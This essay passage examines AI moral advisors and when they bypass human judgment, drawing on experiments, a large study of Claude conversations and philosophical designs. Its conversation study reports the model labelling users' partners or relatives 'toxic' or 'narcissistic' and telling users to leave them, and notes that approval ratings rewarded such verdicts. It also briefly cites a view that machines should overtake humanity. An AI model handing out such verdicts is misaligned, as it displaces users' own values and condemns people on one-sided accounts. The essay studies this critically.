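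Distrust may also stop people from asking for AI moral advice at all. Every participant in these experiments received advice, whether or not they would have looked for it. A person who would never consult a chatbot about her uncle still reads the four sentences a researcher shows her, and moving a slider takes little effort. If so, surveys of distrust may help predict who will use AI moral advisors, but they are a bad guide to how much the advice influences people who read it.

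The influence is usually modest. A shift of 7 or 13 points on a 100-point scale leaves most people closer to their first answer than to the advice. But a model that gives similar advice to millions of people can shift the moral views of a whole population slightly in one direction, which no single friend or priest can do.

### Moral questions in real conversations

People who bring moral questions to a chatbot have already overcome any reluctance to ask. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of trouble in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used models to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them.

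One thing they measured was "value judgment distortion potential". A conversation has this potential if the user lets the model decide what is right or what she should value, so that the model's values could replace her own. In a mild case, the user occasionally asks for the model's opinion on a question of values but still decides for herself. In a moderate case, she treats the model as the judge of right and wrong, for example by asking it whether she is a good person. In a severe case, she systematically hands over moral judgment to the model and may say that she trusts only its guidance.

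According to Anthropic's summary of the research, severe cases occurred in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, which would be roughly 700 in the sample. Moderate cases made up about 1 in 210 and mild ones about 1 in 70. These averages include many conversations about software, where distortion hardly comes up. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

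The severe cases often involved users who repeatedly asked the model to judge a partner, a relative or themselves. The model called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, instead of asking what the users wanted from the relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely argued with them. Like Tom, a partner in such a case is judged on one person's account and can't reply.

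The researchers could identify only potential distortion, because they could see that a user had asked for a verdict but not what she would have thought without it. They found no conversation in the main sample in which a user's values had clearly been distorted, but they warn that this is weak evidence that it didn't happen. People don't usually come back to tell a chatbot that it changed their values, and some may never notice.

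The rates are approximate. When the researchers compared the classifying model's ratings with human ratings, more than 95% were within one level. But the scale has only four levels, and moderate cases are ten times as common as severe ones, so one-level errors could change the severe rate a lot.

### Why users like it

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This was true of value judgments as well as of beliefs and actions. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user's values or actions had actually been distorted. That drop is partly a result of the method, which counted a user's expression of regret as one of the signs.

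People who choose to rate a conversation aren't typical users, and a high rating doesn't show that they liked being told what to think. They may have been grateful for sympathy or a clear answer. High ratings are still a problem for developers who train models on users' approval, because a model could learn from them to give verdicts. The researchers tested this with one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. When the researchers chose the answers it scored highest on 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour, verdicts and similar responses became neither much more nor much less common.

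Sharma and colleagues don't think deferring is harmful in itself. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to give someone else authority over them. In their view, deferring is harmful when a person ends up with false beliefs or value judgments that aren't really hers, or acts against her values. By that standard, Mara isn't harmed if she follows advice to phone Tom and the advice fits what she cares about.

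They take the same view of deskilling. Losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her, or to act on it. Somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no worse off in their sense. This limit on the worry about deskilling is sensible, but it does little to reduce the worry about moral judgment, which people need for all three. If Mara stopped noticing when completing a form would betray a confidence, she couldn't tell whether the software's advice still matched her values.

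## The conditions under which automated moral reasoning bypasses judgment

Mara could consult an AI system about every reference she writes and still judge each one, but she could also send a single letter it drafted without judging anything. The table lists six conditions that can lead someone to bypass judgment and whether each is enough by itself.

| Condition | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|
| The system selects the facts, and the person can't see what it left out | It bypasses her noticing, but not her decision |
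| It gives a verdict without reasons she can test | No |
| Its answer displaces her own reasons | Yes |
| Refusing its answer is costly | Only if she has no time to judge |
| Repeated use removes practice | No |
| Nobody can answer for the decision | No |

### Facts the person never sees

Suppose the office software summarizes Tom's file in half a page and leaves out his message about his father because it looks private. Mara reads the summary carefully, thinks hard about the missed deadlines and writes a candid letter. She judged how to answer the employer, but the software determined which facts she had. She can't correct the omission because she doesn't know about it.

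Nathan Wood and Andrew Rebera describe a military example in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier but not register that he is bathing or enjoying the sunshine, details that might make a human soldier hesitate to shoot. They add that when a system is opaque, meaning that nobody can see how it gets from input to output, its users can't be certain which factors it considered.

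People always depend on somebody's selection of the evidence, though. A judge hears only what the lawyers present, and Mara would never read every email about Tom. But in court, two opposing sides select the evidence, and each can point out what the other left out. Mara would have some of that protection if the software listed what it had omitted, even as briefly as "one personal message", and let her open the file.

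### Verdicts without reasons

In Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022), the ethicist Nikolaj Møller imagines Ann and Greg, a couple who want a family but worry about the environmental impact of another person. They tell a moral advice app about their commitments and ask whether to have a child, adopt one or have none. The app recommends having none but gives no reason, so they can't tell whether there was a good objection to adoption or the app failed to take it into account.

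People who receive a moral verdict from an automated system without any supporting reasons can still weigh it against their own reasons. The verdict doesn't bypass their judgment by itself, but it gives them very little to judge with.

Explaining an AI's moral advice doesn't reliably prevent it from bypassing judgment. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 moral dilemmas, AI recommendations with reasoning influenced participants about as much as social pressure from other people did, while unexplained recommendations had less effect. The paper interprets this as evidence that participants worked the AI's arguments into their own thinking, and some probably did. But in interviews, many mentioned the AI's intellectual superiority, its access to humanity's ethical norms and its freedom from emotional bias. These are reasons to trust the adviser, and a person can hold them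 without examining any argument about the case.

### Answers that displace the person's reasons

Suppose Mara has considered Tom's confidence and the ambulance patients. The system recommends candour, and she drops both considerations although its advice doesn't answer either one. This bypasses her judgment even if none of the other conditions holds, so that the system has shown her every fact and fully explained its recommendation, and she has had all afternoon to decide.

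Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* draws on Adam Smith, who thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. The essay argues that a person has to do this imagining herself. If an AI system gives her the spectator's verdict, she skips the step by which she would have judged her own conduct.

A person may deliberately bypass her own judgment on a moral question and have good reasons for doing so. Susan suspected that she was making excuses for her friends' pranks, so it was sensible for her to accept somebody else's answer. Her deference was responsible because she used judgment to decide whom to trust, but she didn't judge the pranks herself.

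### Refusals that cost too much

Mara's company might set its software to send each drafted reference at five o'clock unless the manager stops it and files a written explanation. On a busy day she will probably let the letter go out. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Lara and Deckers describe a moral form of this pressure. If everyone regards a system's answers as correct, anyone who disagrees with them looks immoral, so few people will want to disagree.

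Making it difficult to disagree with a system doesn't by itself stop anyone from thinking. Mara may see that the draft is unfair and let it go to avoid trouble. The system has then overruled her judgment without bypassing it. This is no better for Tom, but at least somebody knows that the letter is unfair. The difficulty bypasses judgment by itself only when it leaves no time to judge. Wood and Rebera mention high-frequency trading, where no human supervisor is fast enough to intervene. In slower work, a default does most harm when the system gives a verdict without reasons, because a manager with no reasons to examine and five minutes left won't have much to put in a written explanation.

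### Lost practice and missing answers

A manager who has sent two hundred references drafted by an automated system can still write Tom's herself, so repeated use doesn't bypass any particular judgment, but it may affect how well she judges. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes and colleagues ask what happens after "decoupling", when a person can no longer consult the system. If she acted well only by following its instructions, she will be no better than she was before she had it. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's related point that using AI to act as if one had a special form of intelligence is easier than becoming truly enhanced.

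Mara also needs her skill while the system is running, to notice a missing fact or a bad reason. Deskilling therefore makes the other conditions more dangerous.

Suppose, finally, that Tom loses the job and asks why his reference called him unreliable. Mara replies that the software wrote the reference, and the developer replies that a manager approved it. Wood and Rebera hold that giving a task to a machine can redistribute responsibility but never eliminate it. That seems right as a moral claim, but a company can still arrange its work so that nobody accepts responsibility.

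Being answerable for a decision can encourage a person to judge it carefully. If Mara expects to explain the letter to Tom, she has a reason to think about it before she sends it. But a government minister answers for thousands of decisions she never saw, and an anonymous committee may judge with great care even though its members won't have to answer for the result.

### A manager with a rule

All six conditions can hold without a machine. The manager who treats "never lie" as a complete instruction looks only at whether a statement is false, so the rule determines which facts he considers. He can't test the reasons for the rule if head office never gave any, and head office may punish him for making exceptions. After twenty years, he may not know what to do when a case doesn't fit the rule, and if Tom complains, he can say that he only followed policy. As with the software, though, he has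 stopped judging only when he lets the rule displace everything else he noticed.

Lara and Deckers give an example of how criteria fixed in advance can bypass judgment. Geoff thinks it acceptable to eat mussels, and he comes across unfamiliar animals that look like mussels. If he decided beforehand how closely they must resemble mussels for him to treat them the same way, he would take no account of anything new he learned about them, even if one spoke to him as he was about to put it into boiling water. Lara and Deckers use the example against computers, which they say rely on parameters that somebody specified ahead of time and show no more moral sensitivity than a deckchair. Part of this argument no longer applies to language models, which can pick out relevant facts that nobody listed for them and would surely flag an animal that spoke, but the example still applies to a person following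 a checklist.

Anyone can read the rule "never lie" and see what it leaves out, but nobody can inspect a large model and see what it will overlook. A rule also leaves its user some judgment to exercise, though it may be very little. By Kant's regress, the manager still has to recognize that the sentence he has in mind would be a lie, even if he does this too quickly to notice. Software can take over that step and then write the sentence, so that he exercises no judgment at all.

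### Three designs for an advisor

Lara and Deckers sort proposals for artificial moral advisors into exhaustive, auxiliary and Socratic ones. An exhaustive advisor issues verdicts. According to Landes and colleagues, James Gips thought that machines might reason about morality better than people because machines are tireless, impartial and consistent, and that people could take guidance from them. Eric Dietrich went further and argued that people should let morally superior machines multiply and eventually overtake humanity.

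Lara and Deckers object that leaving every decision to such a system would end moral progress. A system that had learned the common morality of the nineteenth century would have kept that century's views on slavery and the role of women. Developers can update a system, but someone must first notice that its values are wrong, and people who always defer to it are badly placed to do that.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, propose an auxiliary advisor that applies the user's own principles. For example, someone who cares about the environment may want to recycle a paper cup but not know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin go. The advisor gathers these facts and recommends a bin. Its advice is always conditional, of the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". It can ask questions to work out the user's principles, and rank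 options by how well they fit those principles. The designers would also build in moral filters, for example against advice to kill or steal.

People need help applying moral principles consistently. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which caused more illness and death, did not. An advisor that applied a single principle about liberty to all these diseases would have exposed the inconsistency.

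The design works for the paper cup case because the user's principle leaves only facts to find. It works much less well for Tom's reference. Mara could enter "keep confidences" and "be candid with employers", but she has had trouble applying them, and the advisor would do that for her. Her principles would also determine which facts it looked for. If she entered only the principle about confidences, the advisor might never look into the risk to patients. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change, and that people don't always hold them explicitly or recognize them.

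Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to make users think again. Someone who enters utilitarian principles may learn that they require her to give most of her income to charity, and then revise either her giving or her principles. This is Rawls's reflective equilibrium, with a machine supplying the difficult cases. It could work, but users may obey the surprising advice without examining it if they trust the machine, or ignore it if they don't.

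With the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers propose, the user first suggests a solution and later makes the final decision. In between, the assistant asks what she means by a word, whether she knows that two of her claims conflict, or why she thinks her reason is the best one. Lara and Deckers cite an older teaching program about Dax Cowart, a badly burned accident victim who insisted that his doctors stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. From time to time the program asked whether they would grant his request, then showed them something that might change their minds.

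*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) develops the assistant further under the name SocrAI. SocrAI would promote standards of good reasoning, such as logic and factual accuracy, rather than particular moral values. Lara admits that users may not enjoy the questioning and that it will appeal mainly to people who already value an examined life. The people who most need questioning may therefore be the least likely to use it.

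Landes and colleagues class both the exhaustive and the auxiliary designs as authority machines, which tell people what to do. They suspect that users of an auxiliary advisor will feel their moral work is over once they have entered their values. They prefer the Socratic assistant, an inspiration machine, because it helps people make up their own minds. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a similar view among scholars, that such systems should help people reflect rather than act as arbiters.

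This criticism is a little unfair to Giubilini and Savulescu. If their advisor shows Mara several ranked options and the facts behind them, she has plenty of information to make her own judgment, provided she doesn't just take the top option.

### Questions that steer

A question can also imply a moral judgment, as in Landes and colleagues' example of asking a diner, "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" Volkman and Gabriels (2023) note in *AI Moral Enhancement* that Lara and Deckers also want their assistant to check whether a judgment is ethically plausible. Such a check brings in moral content, though Lara and Deckers present it as neutral.

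An assistant's choice of questions steers the user, even when each question is fair. If it asks Mara six questions about patients and none about Tom, she will probably write a candid letter, and she will feel that she reached the decision herself. This makes the assistant's influence harder to notice than if it had told her what to do.

No adviser can ask about everything, so some steering is unavoidable. But a question points Mara to a feature of the case, and she can answer that it doesn't matter or ask for questions from Tom's side. Landes and colleagues add that an assertion can also provoke thought if the user treats it as something to think through. That attitude is hard to produce. In another of their examples, Sonja laughs when Rahij asks whether she ran the right statistical tests, but she has good reason to check when Billy, who is trained in statistics, asks the same question.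 An assistant has to seem competent enough for people to take its questions seriously, but not so competent that they wait for it to supply the answers.

### Mara asks an AI system in three ways

Suppose Mara tells the system that a former employee missed deadlines for three months, asks whether to mention it, and has the system write the reference. It recommends a brief mention and drafts a polite letter about "a period of reduced reliability". She sends it. This combines two patterns that Sharma and colleagues looked for in real conversations: acting on an answer to "What should I do?" without evaluating it, and having the AI produce value-laden writing with little input from the user. Mara didn't mention the father's illness because it never occurred to her. A good system might have asked about it, or advised her to phone Tom. If she had phoned him without considering why, she would have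 done the right thing, but the system would still have bypassed her judgment.

She might instead write her own draft first, describe the whole situation, and ask what she has overlooked. The system lists the other applicants, the patients, and the possibilities that new dispatchers work under supervision and that Tom would like to explain the three months himself. She crosses out some of these and thinks about the rest. But a long list can look complete when it isn't. This one may leave out that she has just typed Tom's secret into a company's computer system, which he might mind as much as having it in the letter. She should at least have left out his name and other identifying details.

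In the third version, the system asks her what she thinks she owes Tom, and whether she would accept the same omission from a referee if she were hiring. When it asks how Tom would want her to handle it, she realizes that she is guessing and calls him. This takes longer, and she could have typed careless answers to get it over with. But she found the gap in her own reasoning, so she is more likely to look for it next time.

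When Mara has one difficult letter and half an hour, the best use is probably to ask the system what she has overlooked. Questioning is better for a new manager who will write hundreds of letters. Either can turn into the first kind of use if Mara ends by asking the system to decide and sends whatever it writes.

### Checking agreed rules

An AI system can also check whether people follow rules that someone else has made. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) calls this moral compliance and distinguishes it from moral decision-making. In the paper's example, a clothing company has committed to a ban on forced labour, and the system's job is to apply that ban consistently.

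In their first four experiments, people thought better of companies that used an AI system for such checks than of companies that used a human. For instance, intention to buy a pair of athletic shoes averaged 4.88 out of 7 with the AI system and 4.53 with an executive. People mainly suspected the humans of ulterior motives, which is understandable because the descriptions had pointed out that cheating would be profitable.

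In the fifth experiment, 302 Americans rated whether an AI system or a human would lead to more ethical results, on a scale where 100 meant the strongest preference for AI. The average was 46.9 for applying existing rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. Both averages are below the midpoint, so people leaned towards the human even for applying rules, though only slightly. All five experiments measured what consumers thought, and none tested whether AI systems check suppliers better than people do.

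Complying with a rule also requires judgment. A ban on forced labour doesn't settle whether it covers workers who are free to resign but owe a recruiter a year's wages. A system can reasonably screen thousands of suppliers, decide the obvious cases and refer that one to a person. Mara's company could likewise use software to flag any reference that seems to reveal medical or family information, and leave the manager to decide whether "family difficulties" reveals too much.

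### When replacement is justified

A system that bypasses someone's judgment may still do more good than harm. When missiles are on their way, nobody has time to test reasons. Wood and Rebera allow that a commander may let an opaque system launch interceptors by itself, perhaps only against missiles and drones. She exercises her judgment earlier, when she sets those limits. But she is judging a policy rather than each launch, so she has to accept that it may go wrong in a case she didn't foresee.

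Wood and Rebera argue more broadly that judgment is a limited resource. The commander in their example can handle the threats she faces now, but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If she insists on making every decision herself, small lapses from fatigue may add up to a disaster, so she does better to delegate some decisions. By default she shouldn't use an opaque system, and she should first look for a more predictable one or a subordinate with time to spare. The weak point is that she has to estimate how much judgment she has left, and tired people are often bad at this. Wood and Rebera accept that some commanders can't do it reliably and shouldn't have such systems.

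Some people judge badly even when rested. In his essay for Media Evolution, Møller argues that it is reasonable to follow any adviser, human or artificial, who is a better judge of the matter than oneself. He looks for advisers who have relevant moral experience and are free from distorting influences. By that standard, people like Susan, who are too close to the case, do well to ask an outsider.

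Møller responds to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that machines can't have moral authority because they have no face or voice in which to show wisdom and compassion. Møller replies that readers find these qualities in authors they have never met, and that a shy man who speaks without authority may still give excellent advice. Both replies are good. A machine's judgment is also sometimes less distorted than a person's because it has no personal attachment to the people involved, though its training may have given it other biases. It is less clear what would count as moral experience for a system that doesn't live with the results of its advice.

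Suppose a system reasons better about references than most managers. Cosmos Institute, which opposes deferring to AI on moral questions, admits that refusing to defer would then start to look like negligence. The outcome for Tom and the patients matters more than developing Mara's judgment, and a company with careless or prejudiced managers would have good reason to let the system decide. The company would still need somebody who could answer Tom's complaint and change the letter. It should also keep some managers writing references themselves, because otherwise nobody could tell when the system had begun to go wrong.

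Delegation can also leave Mara more time for the letters that need it. If she gets forty requests in a week and most ask only for job titles and dates of employment, software can answer those without any loss. But the form about Tom, with its small box for "reliable", looks routine too. Only someone who remembered what he said about his father would set it aside for Mara to answer, so she should do the sorting herself.
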